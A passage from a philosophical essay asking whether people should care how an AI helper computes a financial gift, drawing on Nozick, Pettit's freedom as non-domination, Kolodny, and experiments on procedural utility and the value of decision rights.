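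The second view's reply treats these wishes as one. It contrasts a million you earned with a million that an AI hands you "on a silver platter". But the flat-grant helper also hands you a million that way, and on the second view it is a better helper than the one that gave you $250. So the main complaint must be that your work made no difference to the total, not that some of your money is a gift.

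A commenter on *Free to Optimize* doubted that someone indifferent to how they grew rich would care much how the AI chose its gift. That doubt applies here because, on the second view, your effort was an illusion even though you earned nearly all of the money.

You can reasonably care about controlling how much money you have without caring where it came from. Suppose you inherit a fortune from your grandmother and aren't embarrassed that you didn't earn it. You invest it as carefully as you can for ten years and end with exactly $1,000,000. Then you learn that a trustee who could forecast your decisions added $250 at the start, and would have added whatever was needed to bring you to the same amount if you had decided differently. You could reasonably be annoyed, even though you never wanted to be self-made, because you thought your decisions determined how much you would have.

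This shows that one wish can be met without the other, but we still need a reason to value the second. One reason comes from Nozick's idea of contact with reality. Nozick says that knowledge involves *tracking* the facts, which means roughly that you wouldn't hold the belief if it were false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees shows the right temperature in a room at 20 degrees, but it isn't measuring anything, because it would show the same number in a colder room. Hurka treats achievement as the practical counterpart of knowledge, in which you make the world match your mind rather than your mind match the world. If a belief has to vary with the facts to be knowledge, it is natural to think that a result has to vary with your choices for you to be steering it.

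Someone could accept everything Hurka and Bradford say about achievement and still deny that steering matters too, so the comparison isn't a proof. Hurka requires only that success not be a matter of luck, and Bradford explicitly rejects a test based on similar situations.

Hurka gives more direct support when he explains why games are a lesser good than some other activities. In Suits's utopia, people can produce food or cure diseases by pushing a button. They could still farm or practise medicine as a game, with all the complexity of real farming and medicine, but their work would lack the value of "producing intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist". On this view, part of the value of a process depends on what would have happened without it. The floor helper takes this value away from your first million dollars of work, at least if the money was going to pay for something good in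 itself.

But work has this value only if something would be missing without it. If you want your work to be needed, you want, to that extent, to be at risk of going without what it provides. Hurka thinks a utopia without such work could still be better on balance than a world with it. You could feel the same way about the floor helper, regretting that your work was unnecessary but glad of the security.

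Whether a backup makes your achievement worth less also depends on what you were trying to do. Hurka discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. Parfit claims that the man's life has gone better if Venice survives after his death, and its survival depends crucially on his efforts, than if Venice is destroyed. If a rich foundation would have stepped in had he failed, he should be pleased to hear it, because he wanted Venice to survive. If the news upset him, we might suspect that he had wanted to be the one who saved it. Wanting to steer your own life is not vain, however, since nobody else's good depends on your being indispensable.

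### Does steering make your life go better?

According to hedonism, how a result comes about matters to how well your life goes only if it affects how you feel. According to desire theories, your life goes better when you get what you want, whether or not you find out. So on desire theories, if you want your total to depend on your work, you are better off with the fixed-gift helper, other things being equal.

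But desire theories need some limit on which desires count. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains an example often called the stranger on the train. You meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want her to recover. Much later, when you have forgotten her, she recovers, and you never hear about it. You got what you wanted, but it is hard to believe that her recovery made your life go better. Parfit therefore considers a narrower theory on which only desires about your own life count.

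A wish to steer passes this test because it concerns how your decisions shape your future, but a wish that the helper had done its addition in a different order does not. A wish that the helper should care about you is harder to classify, because it concerns somebody else's mind but also your relationship with them, and many people regard their relationships as part of their lives.

The limit is vague in other ways too. The survival of Venice is not obviously a fact about anyone's life, yet it seems to matter far more to the life of someone who spent fifty years working for it than to that of a tourist who once hoped for it. Similarly, having no control over your wealth might matter more if you have arranged your life around building something up, and less if you had never thought about control until a trader offered you a different helper.

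Critics of Nozick's argument, as Bramble describes them, also doubt the intuition itself, because it is hard to judge whether a life is good for the person living it without also judging whether it is admirable or meaningful. A life that you steer yourself might be more impressive than one with a guaranteed income, but no better for you. Most commentators think we can separate these judgments, though the question isn't settled.

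Even if steering doesn't benefit you, it could still be reasonable to want. You were right to want the stranger to recover, although her recovery did nothing for you. So someone who defends the second view doesn't have to show that the fixed-gift helper makes your life go better. But they would then need a different justification for asking a helper that is trying to benefit you to respect a wish that doesn't benefit you.

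### Is a utility function ever up for grabs?

The reply ends with a refusal to revise your utility function. How much that refusal settles depends on what makes something good for you.

If your actual desires determine whether it is reasonable to care how a helper reaches its decision, you have a strong reason to keep that preference even when it is awkward for the helper. A helper that changed what you wanted to make you easier to satisfy would be replacing the desires it was supposed to serve. However, this doesn't settle how much the preference should count against your wish for security.

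It also matters whether you want to steer for its own sake. You might object to the floor helper only because you assume that it despises you. If that assumption is false, the helper can correct it without changing anything you want for its own sake.

Many philosophers think that what counts is your *corrected desires*, meaning what you would want if you were well informed and thinking clearly. The refusal is much weaker on this view, because your present preference is only evidence of what you would want after correction. The wish to steer might pass easily, or you might lose it after thinking about how much of your success came from luck anyway. You can still insist that the helper not change your values by force or trickery, but you can't rule out in advance that you are mistaken.

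Yudkowsky faces a version of this problem because he had proposed that an AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. A commenter on *Free to Optimize* asked whether he would reject the result or resign himself to a future with very little fun if this volition turned out not to favour fun. The same question applies to the wish to steer. If your extrapolated self would happily choose the floor helper, someone has to decide whether the helper should listen to that self or to your present one.

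Value might also be independent of what anyone wants. Nozick said that a connection to reality is important "whether or not we desire it", and denied that the experience machine is defective merely because it fails to give us what we desire. If steering is valuable in the same way, the floor helper takes something good from you even if you don't care about it, so the second view's complaint doesn't depend on the refusal.

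That would strengthen the complaint, but defenders of the second view may not like what it implies. Suppose your neighbour has never wanted to steer her own life and asks for a floor helper. On this account, she too would lose something of value, so a helper concerned only with what is good for her would have some reason to refuse and give her a fixed $250 instead. She could reply that her utility function, too, should be taken as given.

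## Do freedom and respect already depend on how someone else would decide?

Few people would accept the neighbour's reply from a slave who said he was happy with his master. Most of us think the slave is unfree whether or not he minds, and would still be unfree if his master never gave him an order. If that is right, freedom is a familiar value that depends on more than what actually happens to a person, and the preference in the second view is less strange than it seemed.

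### The kindly master

Philip Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) traces this idea of freedom to ancient Rome, where a slave depended on the will of his master, the *dominus*, however much the master let him do. Philosophers call the modern version *freedom as non-domination* and its supporters republicans, after the Roman republic.

On Pettit's account, somebody *interferes* with your choice if they remove one of your options, replace it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), mislead you about it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things. They *dominate* you in that choice if they have the power to interfere more or less at will, even if they never use it. Suppose your employer could fire you for speaking out about the government but lets everyone say what they like at election time. You speak freely only because she is willing to let you, so by this definition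 she still dominates you. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects your *basic liberties*, the choices that people in your society need for a flourishing life, such as speaking, moving home and managing your own affairs.

Pettit (2018), in *Restating the claims*, also discusses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. As Pettit imagines him, Torvald doesn't want to dominate his wife. But the law gives him so much power that she can read the books and see the friends she likes only with his permission. Nora will be free only when Torvald no longer has this power, however kindly he treats her.

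### The helper's power and its policy

The kindly master could interfere but has no plan to. The floor helper's rule would have cancelled the effect of an idle year on your total, so the helper is more like Frankfurt's Black, who was ready to step in if Jones wavered. Pettit objects to the master even without such a plan, so anyone who agrees with him can't dismiss the second view's objection to the floor helper just because your year would have gone the same way with a fixed-gift helper.

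But by Pettit's definition, the floor helper interferes very little. It doesn't threaten or mislead you. At most, it replaces an idle year that leaves you poor with one that leaves you rich. The other helper also makes that replacement, and gives you far more money when you work, so the amount of interference doesn't explain why the second view prefers the flat-grant helper.

The helpers' power doesn't explain it either. An AI that knows your mind and can hand out a million dollars could probably do a great deal to you if it chose, whichever policy it now follows. For Pettit, what matters is whether anything stops it. For the second view, what matters is whether your work counts:

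| Helper | Can it interfere at will? | Does your work change your total below $1,000,000 of earnings? | Who objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor helper that nobody controls | Yes | No | Pettit and the second view |
| Floor helper under effective legal control | No | No | The second view |
| Flat-grant helper that nobody controls | Yes | Yes | Pettit |
| Flat-grant helper under effective legal control | No | Yes | Neither |

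Republicans object only to arbitrary power, which is why the second row treats the floor helper more generously than readers might expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty*, they think interference is compatible with freedom if institutions make it follow the avowed interests of the people affected. Pettit also wants welfare laws, partly so that nobody can use another person's poverty to extract a contract that leads to domination. On his view, a law that topped up low incomes could therefore make people freer, though someone who wanted every dollar of their work to count might still complain.

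Pettit's demand is also harder for a helper to meet. The floor helper can satisfy you by switching to a flat grant if you hold the second view, but no gift will satisfy you if you object to its power, because it could still change its mind about the gift. On the first view, a helper is to be pitied if its client minds its algorithm, but that helper could at least have tried a different one.

Pettit does think one fact about the helper's mind matters, because an agent can dominate someone only if it knows about its power. If the helper could empty your bank account but didn't know it, it would not yet dominate you. But this has little to do with how it calculated your $250.

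### Is it only the risk that matters?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think we can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without redefining freedom. They defend a version of *negative freedom*, on which you are unfree to do something only if other people make it impossible. The kindly master seems to be a problem for this view, since he hasn't prevented anything.

Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, answers by counting combinations of actions. Someone who can do only one of three things has three options, while someone who can do any combination of them has seven. A bandit who says "Your money or your life" lets you keep your money or walk away, but not both. A slave who can get what he wants only by flattering his master has fewer combinations open to him than someone who doesn't need to flatter anyone.

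Carter also takes into account how likely it is that somebody would stop you if you tried each combination of actions. Even if the master never interferes, the chance that he would makes the slave less free. Carter argues that his definition and the republican one therefore give nearly the same rankings of who is freer than whom. But as Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that the slave's unfreedom then depends on probability and contingent fact.

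Suppose the master is so gentle that the chance of his ever interfering is one in a billion. On Carter and Kramer's view, his power barely reduces the slave's freedom, at least if the slave doesn't have to please him. Pettit replies that being in someone's power is a reason to worry in addition to the chance that they will interfere, and that this reason remains however small the chance becomes.

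In *Restating the claims*, Pettit explains why we might treat people differently from other dangers. We get vaccinated to make an illness less likely, and we are satisfied if the risk is low enough. But we want the law to protect us from other people even when they wish us well, because whether they harm us is up to them. Someone who cares only about risk will find this unconvincing, and it is hard to see what further argument could persuade them.

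Republicans also have trouble saying how much protection is enough. If freedom required interference to be impossible, nobody would be free to walk down the street, because somebody might stab them. Some republicans therefore require only that nobody can interfere with impunity. But it is unclear whether prosecuting 70 per cent of stabbings would be enough, and some people would still be stabbed even if every stabbing were prosecuted (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

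In one way, Carter's account suits the second view better than Pettit's does. Carter says you are already unfree to do something if somebody would step in to make it impossible when you tried. The kindly master probably wouldn't step in. But a floor helper that waits until December certainly would, so you are unfree to take the year off and finish it with only $250. (If the helper pays in January, this again depends on letting its forecast change with your decision.)

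However, Carter adds up all your possible courses of action, and money opens up many of them. If you can't buy a train ticket, for example, someone will stop you from taking the train. After an idle year, you could do far more with the floor helper's $1,000,000 than with the fixed-gift helper's $250. After a year of work, you would have the same sum with either helper. So on this account, the floor helper probably leaves you freer, even though it takes away the chance to be idle and poor. Someone who holds the second view has to explain why losing that chance matters so much, and the best explanation is still that they want their own decisions to determine how well they do.

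### Do people object to power or to rank?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that non-domination is what we care about. His *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025) calls the concern with domination "an unstable amalgam" of a wish to be safe from invasion and an objection to social hierarchy, in which one person ranks below another. On this account, the kindly master wrongs the slave by making him an inferior.

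As Pettit describes Kolodny's theory, this inferiority arises only if the master has more power and either he uses or welcomes it or the slave submits to it, for example by feeling afraid, or grateful that the master is so gentle. Kolodny thinks the objection should rest on what actually happens, and he accuses republicans of worrying about mere possibilities. If being able to interfere is enough for domination, he argues, then everyone is always dominated, because other people could always join together against them.

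Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the master, as he is now, to interfere with the slave, whereas it is only possible *that* some strangers will one day form a gang, and no gang has power over you until they do. Pettit and Frank Lovett give the example of a café full of hostile racists. The racists dominate a customer if each of them knows the others would back him up, but not if each thinks he is alone. Kolodny answers that the strangers' ignorance of their joint strength is hardly the kind of external constraint that republicans want.

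Icardi (2025) argues in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* that some of Kolodny's objections lose their force if domination requires a robust, structural inequality of power. Kolodny replies that such a theory is really about hierarchy and therefore confirms his diagnosis.

If Kolodny is right, the slave's case gives very little support to the second view. He thinks that only natural persons can rank above or below one another, so an AI couldn't make you its inferior. A helper you had never heard of couldn't do so even if it were human, because you would have no relationship with it. A gift of $250 also hardly counts as an invasion. The complaint would make more sense against a rich uncle who followed the floor policy and expected you to visit him every January to show your gratitude.

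But Pettit's distinction is useful to the second view even if Kolodny is right about slavery. A glass is fragile now, even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, the floor helper's readiness to make up any shortfall was a fact about the actual helper. If you found it troubling that a life could be worse when nothing in it had gone differently, you can at least point to the difference in the helper's policy.

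### A friend while it's convenient

Pettit extended the idea beyond politics in his book *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), whose argument he restates and defends in *Restating the claims*. He argues that friendship, honesty and respect depend on what someone would do if things were different.

Suppose you need to go to hospital every Thursday for a month, and Ann and Ben share the driving equally. If a friend had invited Ann to a party on one of her evenings, she would still have driven you, whereas Ben would have gone to the party. Nobody invited either of them, so you got the same number of lifts from each, but Ben was only a fair-weather friend.

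Pettit calls the lifts a *thin benefit*. To give you friendship as well, Ann must be disposed to help you across a range of other circumstances. She needn't drive you if you no longer need a lift, if she has a weightier reason to be elsewhere, such as her own child having just been hurt, or if she has a good excuse, such as a car that won't start. A party doesn't count as a weightier reason or a good excuse.

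Honesty and respect work in a similar way. An honest person tells you the truth and would have done so even if a lie had been more convenient. Someone who respects you doesn't interfere with your basic liberties, and wouldn't even if they disliked what you chose. In each case, very unlikely circumstances count as much as likely ones. Pettit takes an example from Oscar Wilde's comedy about a man called Jack, who could lose a woman's love because of his name. If you love someone, you should go on caring for them even in the unlikely event that they turn out to have a name you dislike.

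The second view has the same structure as the example of Ann and Ben, who both gave you lifts. The floor helper and the fixed-gift helper both give you $250, and you value them differently because of what they would have done in other circumstances. But this comparison counts against the second view, because the floor helper is the better friend. It would have made up your income if you had spent the year in hospital.

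Respect gives the second view more support. Pettit says that in a choice between X and Y, you need others to let you do X if you prefer X, and Y if you prefer Y. The floor helper passes this test for the choice between working and being idle. It fails if you wanted to choose between a guaranteed fortune and one that depended on your work, because it made that choice for you. Pettit also accepts the philosopher Dorothea Gädeke's suggestion that the demands of respect may limit the demands of love. A caring helper might then have to refrain from guaranteeing your fortune, just as a good parent might have to let an adult child run a business badly.

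### Does it matter how a friend thinks?

Two of Pettit's critics, Benjamin Ferguson and Sven Nyholm, took him to be saying that we value love because it makes care more secure. As Pettit reports their objections, Ferguson pointed out that we may not value a person's love even though it makes us less vulnerable to them. He added that a wish to be less vulnerable can't explain why we value loving others as well as being loved. Nyholm argued that love is good in itself and involves much more than a reliable readiness to provide care.

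Pettit replies that he was trying to explain why unlikely circumstances matter so much to us once we are in a loving relationship, not why love is valuable. Similarly, it is good for someone to keep a promise to you, but this doesn't show that the promise was worth making. He also denies that a loving disposition is a separate thing that happens to produce secure care. He compares it to antibodies, whose presence in your blood constitutes immunity rather than later causing it. So he sees no need to choose between valuing Ann's disposition and valuing what she would have done on the night of the party.

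The disposition also affects how Ann thinks. Pettit says that a real friend doesn't calculate, each time you need her, whether she would do better by letting you down. She doesn't treat that as an option. This makes the first view's concern, that a helper can spoil its gift by searching too hard, seem quite ordinary. If you found a spreadsheet in which Ann had weighed each Thursday's lift against a free evening, you would probably be hurt, even though she always came.

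Pettit explains the hurt by saying that someone who calculates is likely to let you down when the figures change. That is a worry about Ann's policy, and the spreadsheet is evidence of that policy. If her calculations would have come out in your favour in every possible circumstance, she would have given you as much security as a real friend would, so you would need another explanation for still minding the spreadsheet. Nyholm's view allows for one, because love may include things that even a complete list of Ann's actions would leave out, but then you would be objecting to the lack of love rather than to the calculation itself.

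Freedom depends even less on what other people think. Pettit says that for someone to respect you fully, they must be disposed to treat you well and the law must also require it. But you could in principle be free among people who resented not being able to interfere with you, as long as they really couldn't. A helper with no goodwill could leave you free in this sense.

Someone who holds the second view can therefore point to the fair-weather friend when told that it is strange to care about gifts nobody made. They can say that they care about the helper's policy, as we all do with our friends, without mentioning its algorithm. But they can't use Pettit to claim that the floor helper's policy is bad. The flat-grant helper may have just as much power over them, and most people would like a friend who is ready to make up any shortfall. They still have to explain why they want their total to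 depend on their own work.

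## Do people in fact care how another agent reached its decision?

Economists have tried to measure whether people want their results to depend on their own work. They call the value of how a result comes about, as opposed to the result itself, *procedural utility*. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2004), for example, argued that independence at work makes people happier by giving them procedural utility.

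It is hard to test outside a laboratory whether people care how a decision is made, because someone who makes her own decisions can also choose the outcomes she prefers. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, think that surveys can't separate the benefit of deciding from the benefit of getting a preferred outcome. An experiment can, if the experimenters hold the outcome fixed and change only who or what decides it.

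### The same loss from a person and from dice

In an *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Blount (1995) compared offers from people with offers from a random device, and found that people responded differently to a bad offer depending on its source. But Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, point out two problems with this experiment. When the offers came from people, participants had to make decisions as both proposer and responder before learning their role, so they had also thought about the proposer's position. In another part, the experimenters made the offers but pretended that they came from other participants, and some people may have noticed the deception.

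Falk and his colleagues avoided both problems in an experiment with 112 students in Zurich. Two players began with 12 points each, worth a Swiss franc apiece. The first player could take up to 6 points from the second or give her up to 6, and the experimenters tripled any points he gave. She could then reward him with some of her own points or spend points to punish him. Each point she spent on punishment took three from him. In one version the first player chose his move, and in the other an experimenter chose it by rolling dice at the second player's desk. The odds of each move matched how often people had chosen it in an earlier experiment, and the second players in both versions saw these odds.

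| Second players' behaviour | First player chose | Dice chose |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded at least one gift | 61% | 35% |
| Punished at least one loss | 55% | 22% |
| Never rewarded or punished | 0% | 30% |
| Average reward after a gift of 6 | 6.55 points | 1.39 points |
| Average punishment after a loss of 6 | 8.09 points | 1.43 points |

People responded much more strongly when a person had chosen the result than when dice had, though some also responded to the dice. The groups were small, with 33 second players in one version and 23 in the other. The players also had to say in advance how they would respond to every possible move. If people get angry at dice only when they have just lost money, this method would exaggerate the difference.

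People also care what the other person could have done instead. In an earlier experiment that Falk and colleagues describe, the proposer could offer to split 10 points 8–2 in their own favour, or choose one alternative. Responders rejected the 8–2 split 44 per cent of the time when the alternative was an equal split, but only 9 per cent of the time when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10. This fits the point, made under the first view, that you wouldn't have complained about $250 from an AI that had nothing more to give.

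People also respond to a decision not to control them. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, compared workers whose employer could choose to control them with workers for whom a third party made that choice. The workers put in more effort when the employer, rather than the third party, decided not to control them. They seemed to be rewarding the employer's trust, since who made the decision should matter little to workers who care only about being left alone.

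However, these experiments measure how people treat whoever made the decision. If someone took 6 points from you, you might punish him because you think he deserves it, and still agree that losing 6 points to the dice would have been just as bad for you. In the $250 case, the helper has gone and you have nobody to reward or punish, so a better test would measure how much people will pay for a different process.

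### What people will pay to decide

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's answer to a different one. *Don't Patronize Me! An Experiment on Preferences for Authorship* (Lübbecke and Schnedler, 2019) reports that participants often bet on themselves even when they thought their partner was more likely to be right, and so gave up money on average. The partner didn't know about the bet, so participants weren't avoiding someone who might try to control them.

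Bartling, Fehr and Herz, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013), used a more elaborate method with Swiss participants. A *principal* can choose a risky project herself or leave the choice to an *agent*. Each of them picks a project and a level of effort. Effort costs money and determines the chance of success. The principal also states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. If she answers carefully, keeping the decision and handing it over are equally good to her at that level.

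Experimenters can measure how much a participant values making a decision herself by asking on what terms she would be indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over. Later, they turn her answers into two lotteries, without telling her they have done so, and ask for the smallest certain payment she would accept in place of each. In an example from Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux's *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2020), keeping the decision gives her an even chance of 195 points or 75. Handing it over gives her a 40 per cent chance of 190 points, and otherwise 100. Suppose she values the first lottery at 140 points and the second at 160. She was indifferent between them when the first also let her decide, so deciding must have been worth 20 points to her. Bartling, Fehr and Herz found that a large majority of participants valued making the decision beyond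 what it could earn them.

This method requires people to make difficult calculations about effort. Freundt and colleagues used a simpler one with 1,422 people online. Each participant first made ten choices between two lotteries, while the researchers adjusted the top prize of one until the participant seemed to like both equally. Participants then had ten chances to either choose between the two lotteries themselves, for a price, or let another participant choose. The other participant received a fixed fee, so had no stake in the choice.

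If you like two lotteries equally, you gain nothing from choosing between them except the choice itself. Yet 53.8 per cent of participants would pay to choose for themselves, giving up 14 per cent of the lottery's value on average. Another 27.1 per cent would pay to have somebody else choose, giving up 9 per cent on average. The remaining 19.1 per cent wouldn't pay for either.

The average price was much the same among the half of participants who had chosen most consistently. This is some evidence that people weren't paying just to get a lottery they preferred, which could have happened if the experimenters misjudged when a participant liked both equally. It is less clear whether people were paying to choose or to avoid leaving the matter to chance, since a stranger's choice may feel like a coin toss. Freundt and her colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these motives.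 The amounts people paid were unrelated to their answers on standard questionnaires about how much control they feel they have, so someone who talks a lot about independence may not pay more for it.

### Freedom, power and interference

Someone who pays to keep the right to make a decision might enjoy choosing, enjoy having power over somebody else, or dislike having somebody else choose for her. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018), in *Decision Rights*, separate these motives by asking whose result depends on whose preferences. A person has *freedom* if her result depends on her own preferences, has *power* if another person's result depends on her preferences, and experiences *interference* if her result depends on another person's preferences. This use of "interference" is broader than Pettit's.

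In its simplest form, their measure of freedom is:

log₂ [P(*o* | *t*) / P(*o*)]

Here P(*o*) is the probability of a result *o* before anyone knows what you want, and P(*o* | *t*) is its probability given that you want *t*. Suppose you are equally likely to prefer either of two cards. If you choose, your preference determines which card you get, so the measure is log₂(1/0.5) = 1. If someone who doesn't know your preference chooses, your preference doesn't affect which card you get, so the measure is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0. Interference is calculated the same way, except that *t* is what the other person wants.

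To apply this measure to the helpers, suppose that before the year begins, you are equally likely to be someone who works and earns $999,750 or someone who prefers to be idle. With the fixed-gift helper, you will end with $1,000,000 or $250, depending only on which you are, so you have one unit of freedom. With the floor helper, you will have $1,000,000 either way, so you have none. You also have one unit with the flat-grant helper and none with the target helper. The added-dollar measure grouped the helpers the same way.

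Interference doesn't distinguish the helpers in this way, because the size of a fixed gift and the height of a floor both depend on what the helper wants. So if people turn out to dislike interference but care little about freedom, they have no particular reason to prefer the fixed-gift helper.

Neri and Rommeswinkel found roughly this, which is evidence against the second view. They put 244 students in Cologne into pairs. Player 1 bid for the right to pick one of two cards, one of which would pay her more than the other. If she lost, Player 2 picked, knowing which card was better for himself but not which was better for her, so her chance of the higher payoff was 50 per cent. With payoffs of 75 and 25 points, someone interested only in her average earnings should bid 25. Participants bid more than their choices in ordinary lotteries predicted, by about a fifth of the difference between the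 two payoffs.

In another version of the game, Player 1 won a box that held a single card, which always paid her the higher sum. Winning stopped Player 2 from interfering but gave Player 1 nothing to choose. If people had been paying extra for freedom, they should have paid less extra in this version, but there was no statistically significant difference. A model based on dislike of interference fitted 77 per cent of the participants best. In the other versions, where dislike of interference can't be distinguished from love of freedom, one or the other best explained the behaviour of 56 per cent. A desire for power best explained the behaviour of about 5 per cent.

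The single-card result comes from only 22 people. Player 2 was also acting in his own interest, and people may feel differently about someone who is trying to help.

Ferreira and his colleagues reached a different conclusion by changing the agent in Bartling, Fehr and Herz's experiment. They analysed the choices of 274 principals in France and Japan. Some faced a human agent, some a computer program, and some a program that decided on behalf of a person who had no say. Comparing the three groups shows how much of the value of deciding depends on there being another person involved:

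| Motive | Value in France (points) | Value in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Not being affected by another person's decision | −1.1 | −12.1 |
| Having power over another person | 5.9 | −9.5 |
| Carrying out your own decision | 36.5 | 40.9 |

Only the last row is clearly different from zero. The principals wanted to decide for themselves even when the alternative was a program rather than a person. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people who have already made a decision may want to carry it out so much that they hardly care about independence from others. Their principals had already picked a project and an effort level, whereas Neri and Rommeswinkel's bidders hadn't yet seen the cards. Someone who has planned a career around making a million may be more like the principals.

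Other evidence suggests that many people don't mind interference at all. In *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2020), most participants would not give up money to reduce other people's influence on their pay when doing so had no other benefit. The minority who would were willing to give up a meaningful part of their earnings.

### Help that leaves the money unchanged

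Lübbecke and Schnedler's experiment is the closest of these to the $250 case, because the person is offered a guarantee that they turn out not to need. Students in Paderborn solved a logic puzzle that looked harder than it was. A second student, whom Lübbecke and Schnedler call the *paternalist*, could pay to replace the solver's answer with the correct one, without knowing whether the solver had already found it. Both students earned a bonus if the submitted answer was correct.

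The solvers then learned whether they had been right. Before finding out whether the paternalist had stepped in, they said whether they would pay 10 cents to refuse the help and submit their own answer. For those who had solved the puzzle, refusing couldn't change the bonus. It also couldn't punish the paternalist, whose earnings didn't depend on it. Yet 49 of the 225 successful solvers (about 22 per cent) chose to refuse.

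A solver who accepted help would get the bonus whether or not her own answer was right, while one who refused would get it only if her answer was right. Some students paid for this difference when they already knew that the bonus would be the same. It resembles the difference between a floor helper and a fixed-gift helper.

The reason might have been pride in front of the paternalist, so Lübbecke and Schnedler varied what he would find out:

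| What the paternalist learned | Successful solvers who refused help |
|---|---|
| Whether the solver refused | 19 of 78 (24%) |
| Whether the solver refused and whether she had been right | 20 of 76 (26%) |
| Only whether she had been right | 10 of 71 (14%) |

In the second group, the paternalist would hear that the solvers had been right whether or not they refused. They did not need to refuse to prove their ability, but just as many did. Even in the last group, where he would never know about a refusal, 14 per cent refused. This was a smaller share than in the second group, so some solvers probably wanted to send him a message, although the statistical evidence for the drop is borderline.

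Some of the students who refused help may have been confused. To check, the experimenters offered students two ways of receiving their money in coins, identical except that one cost 10 cents. About 3.5 per cent chose the one that cost more, far fewer than refused help. In the 2019 sessions, the experimenters also asked how much students would pay to refuse. The average among those who refused was €2.10, about a quarter of their €8 bonus.

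So a minority were willing to pay for something very like what the second view describes. But the comparison with the $250 case is imperfect, because a solver who knew she was right gave up no security by refusing, whereas you would give up a million-dollar safety net by choosing the fixed-gift helper before the year began.

The other difference is that accepting help replaced the solver's work. Her answer stayed in its envelope and an identical one earned the money. The floor helper leaves your work in place and adds $250. The students may have wanted their own work to produce the bonus, or wanted the bonus to depend on whether their work was any good. Refusing help satisfied both wishes, so the experiment doesn't show which they were paying for. Only wanting the bonus to depend on the quality of your work gives you a reason to object to the floor helper.

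The wording of the instructions may also have affected how many people refused help. The instructions called the help "interference" and refusing it "resisting", which could have encouraged some people to refuse. Lübbecke and Schnedler think the wording is more likely to have discouraged people who dislike confrontation from refusing.

### Does any experiment isolate the algorithm?

To show that people care about a helper's algorithm, an experiment would have to change how the helper thinks without changing what it would do in any circumstances. The experiments that come nearest to the $250 case change something else:

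| Experiment | What changed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and colleagues | A person or dice made the same move | Source, and whether anyone intended the result |
| Freundt and colleagues | The participant or someone else chose between equally good lotteries | Source |
| Ferreira and colleagues | The agent was a person, a program, or a program acting for a person | Source |
| Neri and Rommeswinkel | The result depended on different people's preferences | Policy |
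| Lübbecke and Schnedler | The bonus did or didn't depend on the solver's own answer | Policy |

Falk and his colleagues came closest to testing this. Either a person or dice chose the first player's move, and the dice produced each move with the same probability as people had. The first player didn't know how the second player would respond, so his move couldn't depend on her responses. The two cases differed in whether anyone had decided on the move. People cared a great deal about that, so some preferences do seem to depend on what happens inside the other agent.

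Another explanation is that people use a choice to judge how kind the other person is, as in some economic models. If he chose to take 6 points, he would probably treat you badly on other occasions too, but if a dice roll decided it, you have learned nothing about him. The anger would then be about his policy in a wide range of situations. His choice would be evidence of that policy, much as a friend's spreadsheet might be evidence that she would let you down.

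According to Neri and Rommeswinkel, Butler and Miller (2016) studied the separate parts of intention using a game in which one player decides whether to trust another. They varied whether the trusted player acted, could foresee the consequences and had any preference about them. People wanted more compensation for the risk of trusting a player with all three features than for the risk of relying on a random device. They did not want more for trusting a player who acted without foresight or preferences. The experiment varied the trusted player's policy as well as his algorithm, because a player who can foresee the consequences might act differently if the payoffs changed, while a player without foresight would not.

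Experiments with machines have a similar problem. In another version of the experiment by Freundt and her colleagues, people could leave the choice to a coin. The average price they would pay to choose for themselves fell by half, although 46.7 per cent would still pay something. People therefore seem to mind leaving a choice to a coin less than leaving it to a person. But a coin doesn't deliberate, so this result is little evidence of whether they would prefer one deliberating machine to another.

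Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found, according to Lübbecke and Schnedler's summary, that people were reluctant to use forecasting algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could adjust the forecasts at least slightly. Adjusting a forecast changes the result, so the study doesn't isolate people's attitude to the algorithm itself. But it suggests that a small amount of influence can satisfy people. If the same is true of income, you might be content with a helper that let only a modest share of your work affect your total.

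A cleaner test would offer people two helpers with the same published list, showing the gift for each possible level of earnings. One helper would look up the gift, and the other would work it out by simulating the person's year. Participants could check the list, and the experimenters could ask what they would pay to swap helpers. Some people might pay because they didn't believe the list, so the experimenters would also have to ask what participants expected each helper to do.

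### Does wanting it make it reasonable?

Lübbecke and Schnedler report that 10 of the 77 students who got the puzzle wrong refused help, even though they had learned that their answers were wrong and refusing meant giving up any chance of the bonus. Perhaps they cared so much about standing by their own work that they would rather fail with it, or perhaps they had misunderstood. Either way, their refusal doesn't show whether they had a good reason, which makes it hard to treat every costly choice as a guide to what is worth having.

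Counting how many people have each preference doesn't help much either. Freundt and her colleagues found about twice as many people who would pay to choose as people who would pay not to. If that majority showed that choosing is valuable for everyone, Pikulina and Tergiman's majority would show that freedom from interference is not. It is more plausible that people differ, and that a floor helper would suit some of them very well.

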